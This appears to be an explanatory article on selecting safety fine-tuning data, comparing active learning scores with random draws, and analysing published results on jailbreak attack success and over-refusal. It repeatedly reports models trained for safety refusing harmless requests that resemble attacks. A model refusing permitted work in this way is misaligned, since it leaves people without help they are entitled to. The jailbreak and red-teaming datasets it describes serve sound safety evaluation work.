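# Active learning for choosing safety training data, compared with uniform collection

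## What is being selected, and what is the alternative?

Safety fine-tuning means training an existing large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a comparatively small set of further examples to make its behaviour safer. Each example pairs an unsafe prompt, such as a request for help with a burglary, with the safe response the model should give. Active learning is one way of choosing these examples, in which developers use the current model's behaviour to decide which prompts to label or train on next. The alternative is uniform collection, in which developers draw prompts at random from a stated pool, each with the same chance.

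### Safety fine-tuning and its costs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with all the usual parts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The resulting model complied readily with malicious requests, and 44 of the 50 responses they checked by hand were unsafe. They then drew 2,000 questions at random from a dataset of red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model behave harmfully. Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, and the team reviewed the responses by hand. Finally, they repeated the fine-tuning with 100 to 2,000 of these pairs mixed in, which gave them a series of models to compare.

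The team compared them using a test set of new prompts and a judge, meaning a model or person that labels a response harmful or not harmful. Their main judge was a smaller model that scored each response for harm from 0 to 4. As few as 100 safety examples reduced harm, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially.

Most of the safe responses in that dataset are refusals, but safe responses can take other forms. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to an alternative. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sample many responses (rollouts) to the same prompt from the model itself and use one that the judges passed as harmless as the training target.

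Teams spend money on finding or writing the prompts, deciding which responses are safe, and training. Writing refusals now costs almost nothing. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to turn the answers to harmful BeaverTails prompts into about 3,000 refusals for roughly $0.70. Prompts that expose a weakness the model still has are harder to find, and in a field like virology it may take an expert to tell a safe answer from a dangerous one. The budget, meaning the number of examples a team can afford to label or train on, is therefore limited even when text is cheap.

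A bigger budget would not remove the need to choose examples, because more safety data is not always better. When Pham and colleagues added randomly drawn safety examples to the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of attack prompts that drew an unsafe response was 14.4% with 250 examples, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. The last 500 examples lowered the share by less than two percentage points. Meanwhile, the model refused more harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues had already seen this effect with 2,000 safety examples, when their model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, which included questions about killing weeds or shooting a photo. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers the explanation that training ties refusal to the wording of the unsafe prompts, much of which is harmless and also appears in harmless requests.

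### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Papers in this literature often report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model gives a harmful response. The rate depends on the prompts and the judge as much as on the model, so rates from different test sets are not directly comparable. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before any further training, using a majority vote of the same three judges each time. The rate was 11.5% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that present harmful requests as role play or hypotheticals, and 1.1% on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests.

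A related quantity, the harmful rate, is the share of the model's rollouts on a single prompt that the judge labels harmful. Gupta and colleagues computed it from 64 rollouts per prompt, but used only one response per prompt in their final tests. A prompt that produces a harmful response only once in 64 rollouts would most likely pass those tests.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. The standard test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Definitions vary a little. For example, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts both full and partial refusals of safe prompts.

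Neither attack success rate nor over-refusal rate means much alone, since a model can bring the first to zero by refusing everything and the second to zero by answering everything. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model only on the unsafe prompts it failed most often, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak dropped from 11.5% to 2.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (attempts to get round safety training) rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. On plain harmless prompts, its refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 32.0%, so an evaluation with only plain prompts would have missed most of the increase in over-refusal.

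A model's over-refusal rate can't be inferred from its harmful-compliance rate, or the reverse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Some evaluations combine both kinds of error into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score that counts refusing a harmful prompt as a true positive and refusing a harmless one as a false positive. A single score is convenient for ranking methods, but F1 changes with the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test, and the two separate rates are easier to interpret.

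### The active learning loop

Active learning was developed before chatbots, for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) in settings where raw data were cheap and labels expensive. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* and MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* describe much the same procedure, which works as follows when applied to safety examples.

1. Draw a small seed set at random from the pool of candidate prompts, label it, and train the model on it.
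2. Run the current model on the remaining prompts and give each an acquisition score, a number that estimates how much the model would learn from it.
3. Choose a batch of prompts with high scores.
4. Label the batch. In safety fine-tuning this means judging responses and supplying a safe target for each prompt.
5. Add the batch to the training data and retrain.
6. Score the remaining prompts again with the retrained model, and repeat until the budget runs out or the model does well enough on a held-out test.

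Teams that start from a model with some safety training can skip the seed set. They choose prompts in batches because retraining a large model after every label would take too much compute. The top-ranked prompts in a batch may be near-copies of each other, so many methods also require the batch to be varied.

The full loop differs from one-off data selection because it rescores the prompts after each round of training. A prompt that the model fails on half the time in round one may be easy for it after the first batch, and rescoring would then shift the budget to other prompts. Gupta and colleagues score every prompt once, with the original model, and train on the prompts in ranked order. The model's behaviour determines that order, so their method is one round of the loop, with scores that go out of date as training proceeds.

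Pham and colleagues call their method "behavior-aware", but the model being trained has no influence on which examples they choose. "Behavior" here refers to whether the written response in a stored example refuses. They describe their methods as one-shot and leave adaptive ones to future work. One of their methods is stratified sampling, in which a language model sorts the safety examples into categories of harm and the team then draws at random within each category, so that every category is represented. Stratified sampling is much simpler than active learning, though the literature often groups the two together. An experiment that compares active learning with a plain random draw but not a stratified one does not show whether the model's feedback was needed or whether an even spread over categories would have done as well.

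The MIT notes also distinguish active learning from core-set selection, which reduces an already labeled dataset to a representative subset. Core-set selection saves training time but not the cost of labeling, which has already been paid.

### Three meanings of a random draw

Papers use "random" or "uniform" for quite different baselines. Pham and colleagues draw from a raw pool, the 2,483 instruction–response pairs of the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dataset. The pool is labelled "safe", but its contents vary. Some instructions are harmless, such as a request to demonstrate how to cook something, and a random draw can include these. A method can beat this baseline just by leaving them out.

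Gupta and colleagues drew their random baseline from a pool already filtered by the model's own behaviour. They sampled 5,000 adversarial prompts and ran the 8B model on each 64 times. They dropped the 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful response, since these showed no failure to correct, and the 5 that always did, since these offered no safe rollout to use as a target. The baseline is a random half of the remaining 2,388, or 1,194 prompts, all of which had drawn at least one harmful response. A random draw of 1,194 from the original 5,000 would have included about 570 such prompts.

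Sampling from real user traffic is different again, because common requests appear often and rare ones hardly at all. Yuan and colleagues come closest, with about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's production data, but their sample concentrates on safety-related prompts, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and they used it to evaluate models rather than train them. A sample of all traffic would presumably consist mostly of ordinary requests that are of little use for safety training.

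A gain over one of these baselines does not necessarily carry over to another. Suppose a selection method works only because it discards prompts that the model already handles. It will beat a raw draw, and it will beat a draw from traffic by a wider margin, because such prompts are more common there. It will have no advantage over a filtered draw, because the filter has already removed those prompts. The experiment of Gupta and colleagues isolates what ranking by difficulty adds after filtering. It has no arm trained on a random draw from the original 5,000, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, or whether the discarded prompts would have been useful for something else, such as keeping over-refusal down.

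### The case for choosing: a threshold on a line

The standard argument for active learning is a simple mathematical one about how many labels it takes to locate a threshold. Suppose that every item is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and that an unknown threshold *w* separates the harmless points on its left from the harmful ones on its right. Labeling a point reveals which side of *w* it lies on.

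An active learner can narrow down the threshold *w* by bisection. It asks for the label of the middle point, discards the half of the line that cannot contain *w*, and repeats this on the remaining half. Each label halves the uncertainty, so after *n* labels *w* lies in a stretch of length 2⁻ⁿ. A learner with *n* random labels knows only that *w* lies between the nearest harmless point on one side and the nearest harmful point on the other. Each of these is on average about 1/(*n* + 1) away, so the stretch is about 2/(*n* + 1) long. With 20 labels, bisection leaves about a millionth of the line and random labelling about a tenth. The learner's rule can be wrong only inside that stretch, so its error shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ with bisection and roughly as 1/*n* with random labelling. By Dasgupta's count, active learning needs about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million.

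The exponential saving requires noise-free labels, a single boundary, and a true rule that the learner can represent. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule. According to Dasgupta's survey, noise alone shrinks the guaranteed saving from exponential to a constant factor of about ν when the learner's error rate must be within a margin much smaller than ν of the best rule's. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, active learning needs roughly a tenth of the labels that uniform collection does, which is still useful but a far smaller saving than needing 20 labels instead of a million.

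Adding a second boundary can eliminate the saving. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives an example in which the positive points occupy one short interval on a line. The learner must find a point inside the interval before it can start bisecting. If the interval holds a share ε of the data, finding that point takes on the order of 1/ε labels, about as many as random sampling needs. Rare failures of language models present the same difficulty.

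Safety data doesn't fully meet any of the three conditions. Judges make mistakes, which is why Gupta and colleagues let three of them vote. Some prompts also have no clear label. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common kind of software bug, which could come from an attacker or a security engineer. There are also many boundaries to learn. BeaverTails, a widely used set of test prompts, covers 14 categories of harm. Phrasing matters too, since Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on unsafe questions still complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on instructions did. Finally, nobody can find the true rule by listing the candidates and eliminating them one by one, and a language model has to learn to write a suitable response as well as classify the prompt. The theory gives a reason to try selection, but experiments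 have to show how much it saves in safety training.

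## How can a method tell which unsafe prompts will teach a model most?

Developers can't measure how much a model will learn from a prompt without training on it, so an acquisition score must estimate this from something easier to measure, such as how uncertain the model is, how often it fails, how the example would change its parameters, or how far the prompt is from those already chosen. Different scores often rank the same prompts differently.

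An invented pool of six unsafe prompts shows where they differ. The budget allows training on three. Prompts A and B ask for help with a burglary. C, D and E ask for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, and C and D are near-paraphrases. F asks how to tamper with a medical device and is the only prompt of its kind.

| Prompt | Subject | Harmful rate | Outcome entropy (bits) |
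|---|---|---|---|
| A | burglary | 0 | 0 |
| B | burglary | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| C | phishing | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | phishing, near-paraphrase of C | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | phishing, worded differently | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| F | medical device | 1.0 | 0 |

### Entropy and margin

The simplest scores were designed for classifiers. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and uncertainty sampling means labelling the items on which those probabilities are least decisive. The usual measure is entropy:

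H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of label *i*. Entropy is 0 when one label has probability 1, and 1 bit when two labels each have probability 0.5. Two simpler measures are the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the confidence, which is the highest probability. A low value of either means the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

All three measures rank items identically when there are two labels, but they can differ when there are more, as in a filter that sorts text into several categories of harm. For example, an item with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of 0 and an entropy of 1 bit, while an item with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.57 bits. Margin sampling would choose the first item for labeling, and entropy sampling would choose the second.

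These scores need only one pass of the current classifier over the pool, and no labels. They favour items near the boundary between labels. On the line with a single threshold, the least certain point is next to the current estimate of the threshold, so uncertainty sampling behaves much like bisection. It tends to miss texts that the classifier confidently mislabels. If the classifier gives a harmful text a 99% chance of being harmless, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the text goes to the bottom of the list.

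Developers can apply entropy to a language model by treating "harmful" and "harmless" as the two labels and the harmful rate as the probability of "harmful". The last column of the table shows the resulting outcome entropy. If developers used this score to choose three prompts, they would select C, D and E, which are all about phishing and include two nearly identical prompts. F always produces a harmful response and A never does, so both score 0 bits because their outcomes are equally predictable.

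### Three kinds of doubt about safety

Outcome entropy is one of several things "uncertainty" could mean here. A classifier assigns probabilities to the labels its developers care about, whereas a language model assigns them to the next word, and a judge decides afterwards whether the finished response is safe.

The entropy of a model's words can be high even when its behaviour is perfectly consistent. If a model always refuses a prompt but picks among eight equally likely wordings, its responses have 3 bits of entropy, while the outcome has none. If it recites the same dangerous instructions every time, its responses have no entropy either. Ranking prompts by word entropy would therefore put the prompt the model always refuses above the one it always answers dangerously.

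The variance of outcomes over rollouts does not depend on wording. For a harmful rate *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*), which ranks prompts in the same order as outcome entropy. Measuring it requires a judge and many rollouts, which can still easily miss rare failures. Even with 64 rollouts, prompt B has a 27% chance of producing no harmful response and looking just like prompt A.

A judge's uncertainty is distinct from variation in the model's responses. Suppose a model gives the same borderline response in every rollout, and two of three judges call it harmful. By majority vote, the harmful rate is 1.0 and the outcome entropy is 0, even though the vote was as close as possible. More rollouts won't resolve the disagreement, but a clearer policy or an expert might. Labeling such prompts can help improve the judge, but they're poor training examples for the model until someone has decided what the safe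 response is.

The method of training also affects which quantity is useful. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own rollouts instead of from target responses. They use a common algorithm that turns the reward *r* of each rollout into an "advantage":

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

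The group is the set of rollouts for one prompt, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every rollout earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Prompts A and F would be equally useless under this algorithm, so it makes sense to prefer prompts with mixed outcomes. In supervised fine-tuning, however, developers supply the safe response, so F may provide the largest correction in the pool.

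Even in reinforcement learning, the spread of outcomes is an imperfect guide to which labels are worth collecting. Wang and colleagues trained models on maths problems using the model's own majority answer in place of the true one. Performance rose at first and then collapsed, because the majority was sometimes wrong and training reinforced its errors. When they masked the wrong answers, training stayed stable. They then scored each problem by the distance between the advantages computed with the true answer and those computed with the majority answer. Labelling the problems with the largest distance improved the models more than labelling problems chosen at random or by the distribution of responses. Because the score requires the true answer, in practice they train small classifiers to predict the score. They did not test safety data, where confident errors are also a concern.

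### Disagreement between models

One way to look for confident errors is to compare several plausible versions of the model. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from the expected information gain, which is how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate item and every possible label. They show that it equals a difference between two entropies of the label, which are much easier to compute:

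score(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ( H[y | x, θ] )

Here *x* is the item, *y* its unknown label, *D* the data so far and θ one plausible setting of the parameters. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction across all settings. The second is the average entropy of the settings' individual predictions. The score is high when each setting gives one answer a high probability but the answers differ between settings.

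If one of two versions always complies with prompt C and the other always refuses, the averaged harmful rate is 0.5, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the score is 1 bit. If both versions comply half the time, both terms are 1 bit and the score is 0. Plain entropy is the same in both cases. In the second case, both versions give the same 50% chance of compliance, so observing one more outcome provides little evidence about which version is right. Houlsby and colleagues note that scoring without the second term can lead to repeatedly selecting inherently noisy items.

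Developers need several versions of the model to compute this score. They can train a few separately, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, which takes less compute but is cruder. The score can also miss an error that all the versions share. F gets a high score if a differently trained version would refuse it, but if every version fails on F every time, both terms are zero and F goes to the bottom of the list again.

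Large batches cause a further problem. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that users of this score usually take the top few items at once, which amounts to scoring a batch by the sum of its items' scores. A label for either C or D would settle most of the doubt about the other, but the sum counts that shared doubt twice.

### Harmful rate

A more direct approach is to rank prompts by harmful rate, which Gupta and colleagues compute for a prompt *p* with *K* rollouts as

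hr(p) = (number of rollouts that a majority of judges label harmful) / K

Computing the score requires only sampling from the model and a judge to read the results, without a target response or access to the model's parameters. Prompts that cause failures more often rank higher, so in the toy pool F comes first, E second, and C and D joint third. The score is also specific to one model. A 3B model started with an attack success rate of 20.1% on WildJailbreak, well above the 8B model's, so a ranking made with one model may not suit another.

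F can keep its first place only if a safe response to it comes from somewhere other than the target model. Gupta and colleagues train on the model's own safe rollouts, so they leave out prompts on which it always fails or never fails. On the toy pool, their method would drop A and F and select E, C and D, the same three prompts that outcome entropy selects. For prompts like F, they suggest having a stronger model write a safe response and the target model rephrase it, but they leave this to future work.

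High harmful rates are unusual. Of the 2,388 prompts that Gupta and colleagues kept for the 8B model, 115 had a rate of 80% or more, while 741 had a rate below 5%. The ranking therefore separates a small group of prompts on which the model often fails from a larger group on which it fails occasionally. It is less reliable for ordering prompts that rarely cause failures, since a prompt that caused two failures in 64 rollouts may not be worse than one that caused a single failure.

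The score also weights all failures equally, so a rude joke and working instructions for a weapon each count as one harmful rollout. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a better score could include severity and the variety of harmful responses a prompt produces. They argue that a prompt with many distinct harmful completions may expose a broader weakness than one that keeps producing the same completion.

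### Gradient and influence scores

Gradient scores estimate how training on a prompt would change the model. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the target response a low probability. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so each training step moves the parameters the opposite way.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use this to predict how one training example will affect another. Let *z* be a candidate training example, *z′* a validation example that represents the desired behaviour, ℓ the loss and η the size of the training step. After one step of ordinary gradient descent on *z*, the loss on *z′* changes by approximately

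−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

The dot product is large when both examples push the parameters in the same direction. In a model with two parameters, for example, C might have the gradient (1, 0) and F the gradient (0, 2). If the validation example is another phishing prompt with gradient (1, 0), C scores 1 and F scores 0. If it is another medical-device prompt with gradient (0, 1), C scores 0 and F scores 2. Changing the validation example reverses the ranking, even though the pool and the model stay the same.

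Influence functions are a related and more elaborate tool. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) asks how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been absent, and approximates the answer without retraining. *HyperINF* (2024) writes out the version for validation loss:

influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A negative value means giving *z* more weight would lower the loss on *z′*. The extra quantity is *H*, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives describing how the loss curves in every direction. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method has to approximate it or leave it out.

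Gradient scores take more preparation than the others because a gradient depends on the target response as well as the prompt. Someone has to write or generate a safe response for every candidate before scoring. This is easy with stock refusals, but it removes much of the saving when an expert must write the responses. Xia and colleagues also need a warm-up run on a random 5% of the data, and they compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to save storage. *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning* reports that a much smaller model can guide the selection for Llama 3 8B, which reduces the cost, and that the results match or beat random selection on general tasks.

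Gradient scores favour examples that resemble the validation set, but response length can also skew them. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the plain dot product heavily favours short ones. They correct for this by comparing only the directions of the gradients. Without the correction, a selector for safety data would presumably choose curt refusals over longer, more helpful safe answers.

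In the main experiments, which covered general knowledge and reasoning, training on the selected 5% of about 270,000 examples often beat training on all of them. The validation set had several parts, and the method scored each example by the part it helped most, so an example that was useful for only one part could still rank highly. The same rule would help select examples for a rare category of harm, but only if the validation set included an example of that category.

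Later comparisons are more mixed. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested many such scores on language models and found that none was best overall. On some tasks, simpler methods, such as using a language model as a classifier, did as well or better. In one test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The scores became much worse at finding them when the ordinary data also included refusals of toxic prompts. Those refusals look just like safety examples, and the drop suggests that the scores respond partly to an example's subject, not only to whether its response is safe.

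### Coverage and clustering

Coverage methods ignore failure altogether and try to represent the whole pool. They start from embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose a set *S* that minimises the largest distance from any item to its nearest chosen item:

minimise over S: maxᵢ minⱼ∈S Δ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

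Here Δ is the distance between two embeddings. An exact solution is hard to compute, but repeatedly adding the item farthest from everything chosen so far gives a largest distance at most twice the optimum. Sener and Savarese call this core-set selection, though their version works on unlabelled data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the average loss on the chosen items and on the whole pool is bounded by a term that grows with this largest distance, plus one that shrinks as the pool grows.

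With three picks, the rule selects one burglary prompt, one phishing prompt and F, if the embeddings separate the three subjects. It may well pick A, on which the model never fails. If the embeddings come from a fixed external model, the procedure is also closer to stratified sampling than to active learning, because the trained model's behavior cannot affect the choice.

Sener and Savarese tested their method on image classifiers, where it beat all the alternatives they tried. Random sampling beat the uncertainty scores, including one that used the true loss on every image. They attribute this to redundancy within batches, since the most uncertain images clustered together and left much of the pool unrepresented. Choosing the centre of each cluster also worked poorly, because centres lie in dense regions that a random starting sample already covers. Choosing centres therefore misses the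 tails of the data, where rare failures would be.

Farthest-first selection does pick unusual prompts, but it can't distinguish a rare failure from a garbled prompt, because both are far from everything else. Sener and Savarese let their final algorithm leave up to one item in 10,000 uncovered so that outliers don't distort the result, but in a safety pool, one of those items might be the prompt that matters most.

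The method also depends on its embeddings. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, found that core-set selection often did worse than random selection on complex images when the network's architecture was poorly suited to images. They thought the distances it used meant little in those cases. For unsafe prompts, a similar risk is that embeddings group prompts by their role-play framing when the model fails because of the underlying request.

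### The highest scores within each cluster

Hybrid methods try to get useful examples and variety at once. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, divide the pool into clusters C₁ to Cₘ and take the item with the highest entropy from each:

xₖ* = argmax over x in Cₖ of H(p(y | x))

In the toy pool, this selects B, either C or D, and F. F is selected despite its score of zero because no other prompt in its cluster scores higher. If developers replace entropy with the harmful rate, they get B, E and F, the prompts that fail most often in each cluster.

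Hassan and colleagues built training sets for a classifier that sorts Reddit posts into five kinds of risky situation and a harmless class. Posts about emergencies such as fires and crimes made up about 3% of the test set. The hybrid collected 30 emergency examples, plain entropy 24, a random draw 12 and core-set selection none. These counts overstate the gaps because each chosen post came with about five variations written by a language model, so they correspond to roughly five, four, two and no original posts. Still, core-set selection is designed for coverage and found nothing in the rarest category, which shows that spreading choices evenly over embeddings does not guarantee covering every kind of harm.

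The number of clusters matters too. With only two clusters in the toy pool, F would be in a cluster with other prompts, and selecting by entropy would miss it again.

Ash and colleagues built a different hybrid for classifiers, which needs no clusters or target labels. They compute the gradient for each item as if the classifier's own prediction were correct, so items the classifier is less certain about get longer gradients. They pick items at random, favouring those whose gradients lie far from the ones already chosen. In tests on image and tabular data, this generally matched or beat the alternatives. But using the prediction as the label brings back the problem of confident errors, because when a classifier is completely certain, the gradient is zero whether the prediction is right or wrong. If the toy harmful rates were a classifier's probabilities, the algorithm could not distinguish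 F from A.

### What "most informative" depends on

The different rules select these prompts from the toy pool:

| Rule | Prompts selected | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome entropy | C, D, E | 1 of 3 |
| Harmful rate | F, E, and C or D | 2 of 3 |
| Harmful rate without always-failing prompts | E, C, D | 1 of 3 |
| Farthest-first coverage | A or B, one of C to E, F | 3 of 3 |
| Highest entropy in each cluster | B, C or D, F | 3 of 3 |
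| Highest harmful rate in each cluster | B, E, F | 3 of 3 |
| Uniform draw | any three, with F half the time | 1 to 3 |

The best selection depends on the test. This example assumes, generously, that training on one prompt corrects every failure on the same subject, and that the budget allows only one prompt. The first test has 30 prompts on each subject, which fail at the average rate for that subject in the pool. The untrained model gives 19 harmful responses on phishing and 30 on medical devices, so F is the best choice. The second test resembles ordinary use, with 45 prompts on burglary, 44 on phishing and one on medical devices. Phishing accounts for about 28 harmful responses and medical devices for one, so any phishing prompt is a far better choice than F.

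"Most informative" has no meaning until developers have fixed both the score and the distribution of test prompts. Houlsby and colleagues consider it an advantage that information gain doesn't depend on a particular test, since the eventual test is often unknown. But a prompt can reveal a great deal about a model's parameters and have little bearing on the harm the model causes. Gradient scores require a validation set, which makes the choice of test explicit. Somebody still has to decide whether one set of working instructions for sabotaging a medical device matters more than 28 phishing emails, because an attack success rate counts each of these outputs once.

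## Does training on the hardest prompts beat training on a random draw?

Training on the prompts a model fails most often has reduced successful attacks more than training on a random draw, but has also made models refuse more harmless requests that look like attacks. The main evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who ranked prompts by harmful rate and compared the hardest half of a pool with a random half. They tested two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the result may not hold for larger models or other families.

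### Five training sets from one pool

Both models started with the same 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Each model gave 64 responses to each prompt, and Gupta and colleagues had three safety classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) vote on whether each response was safe. They dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, which left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe responses at random as the training target and used it wherever the prompt appeared. The hard and random sets for a model therefore differ only in which prompts they contain and the order of those prompts.

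They also collected harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks, which wrap an innocent request in role play or a hypothetical. They sampled 3,000 of these, drew four responses to each, and used one that was not a refusal as the target. The 8B model gave at least one such response for about 91% of the prompts.

They built five training sets from this material. The numbers below are for the 8B model at the point where they compared results. The sets for the 3B model are slightly larger, with 1,244 prompts instead of 1,194.

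| Training set | Contents | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | the 1,194 unsafe prompts with the highest harmful rates | hardest first |
| Random | 1,194 unsafe prompts drawn at random from the 2,388 | random |
| Control | 1,194 plain harmless prompts | random |
| Hard-Mixed | Hard, alternating with 1,194 attack-like harmless prompts | hardest first |
| Random-Mixed | Random, alternating with the same 1,194 attack-like harmless prompts | random |

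The control set shows how much of any change comes from fine-tuning in general. All the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed.

### Fewer successful attacks

The results on WildJailbreak's test prompts were as follows. "Refusal" is the share of attack-like harmless prompts that the model refused.

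| Training set | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Refusal, 8B | Refusal, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 11.8% | 32.4% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 1.1% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 91.4% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 3.4% | 49.0% | 66.2% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 6.8% | 30.0% | 52.4% |

When the models trained only on unsafe prompts, choosing the hardest prompts made little difference. The hardest half did one percentage point better than the random half on the 8B model and slightly worse on the 3B model. Training on either half made the models refuse most requests that resembled an attack, whatever their purpose. This brought attack success close to zero, which left little room for one half to beat the other.

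Hard prompts did better than a random draw once the training data also included harmless prompts. Hard-Mixed, which used the hardest half of the prompts, had an attack success rate 2.8 percentage points lower than Random-Mixed on the 8B model and 3.4 points lower on the 3B model. These are relative reductions of 35% and 50%.

A second set of adversarial prompts, from WildGuardMix, gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. Hard-Mixed scored 2.9% against 4.4% for Random-Mixed on the 8B model, and 1.8% against 3.8% on the 3B model. But the 8B model had scored 3.2% before further training, so Random-Mixed made it worse on this test and Hard-Mixed barely improved it. The harmless half of the mixture may be responsible, since training on plain harmless prompts alone raised the rate to about 5%. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models stayed well below the starting level on all three of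 their safety tests, but their figures for the 8B model contradict this.

The mixed models had almost no room left to improve on ClearHarm. Both 8B models scored 0.1% or less, while the 3B models scored 0.0% with Hard-Mixed and 1.7% with Random-Mixed.

### More refusals of harmless requests

Hard-Mixed refused more of the attack-like harmless prompts than Random-Mixed did, 49.0% against 30.0% on the 8B model and 66.2% against 52.4% on the 3B model. It also refused more of the harmless adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix, by 11 and 18 points. On plain harmless prompts, Hard-Mixed refused slightly fewer than Random-Mixed on the 8B model (14.3% against 16.7%) but more on the 3B model (19.0% against 13.7%).

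Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the hardest prompts learns to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. The random half also includes prompts the model already handles well most of the time, and they think this wider range teaches it finer distinctions that carry over to harmless prompts. They did not test this explanation. The targets may also differ between the two halves. If the hardest prompts came with more flat refusals and fewer harmless answers, that alone would teach the model to refuse more often. Counting the refusals among the targets in each half would help separate the two explanations.

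If the 8B model received 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests that look like attacks, training on the hardest half instead of the random half would prevent 28 harmful responses and cause 190 extra refusals, or about seven extra refusals for each harmful response prevented. For the 3B model, the figures are 34 and 138, or about four to one. Attacks and their harmless lookalikes are unlikely to be equally common in real use, so the ratio for a deployed model could be very different.

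A developer who wants fewer successful attacks could also keep the random draw and add fewer harmless prompts. Selection is worth the extra work only if it gives a better combination of attack success and over-refusal than this simpler change. Gupta and colleagues tested only two proportions, either no harmless prompts or one for each unsafe prompt, but their figures allow a rough check. Suppose 58% of requests went to the 8B model trained on Random and the rest to the one trained on Random-Mixed. This blend would have an attack success rate of 5.1%, the same as Hard-Mixed, but would refuse about 58% of attack-like harmless prompts, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. For the 3B model, the blend that matches Hard-Mixed on attack success would refuse about 75% of these prompts, compared with 66% for Hard-Mixed.

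Hard selection therefore looks better than the blend by about nine points of refusal on each model. But this check is lenient, because a single model trained with an intermediate share of harmless prompts might well beat a blend of two models. Chance could also produce a nine-point gap with a test set of this size.

### Sampling error and training runs

The number of test prompts limits how precisely anyone can measure these gaps. If two models have failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

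√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

The true difference usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured difference. Gupta and colleagues don't state how many test prompts they used. Every refusal rate they give for WildJailbreak's harmless prompts matches a whole number of refusals out of 210, so that set very probably has 210 prompts. The intervals below are based on an assumed 2,000 harmful prompts.

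| Comparison on WildJailbreak | Model | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Random minus Hard | 8B | 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Attack success, Random minus Hard | 3B | −0.2 | −0.8 to 0.4 |
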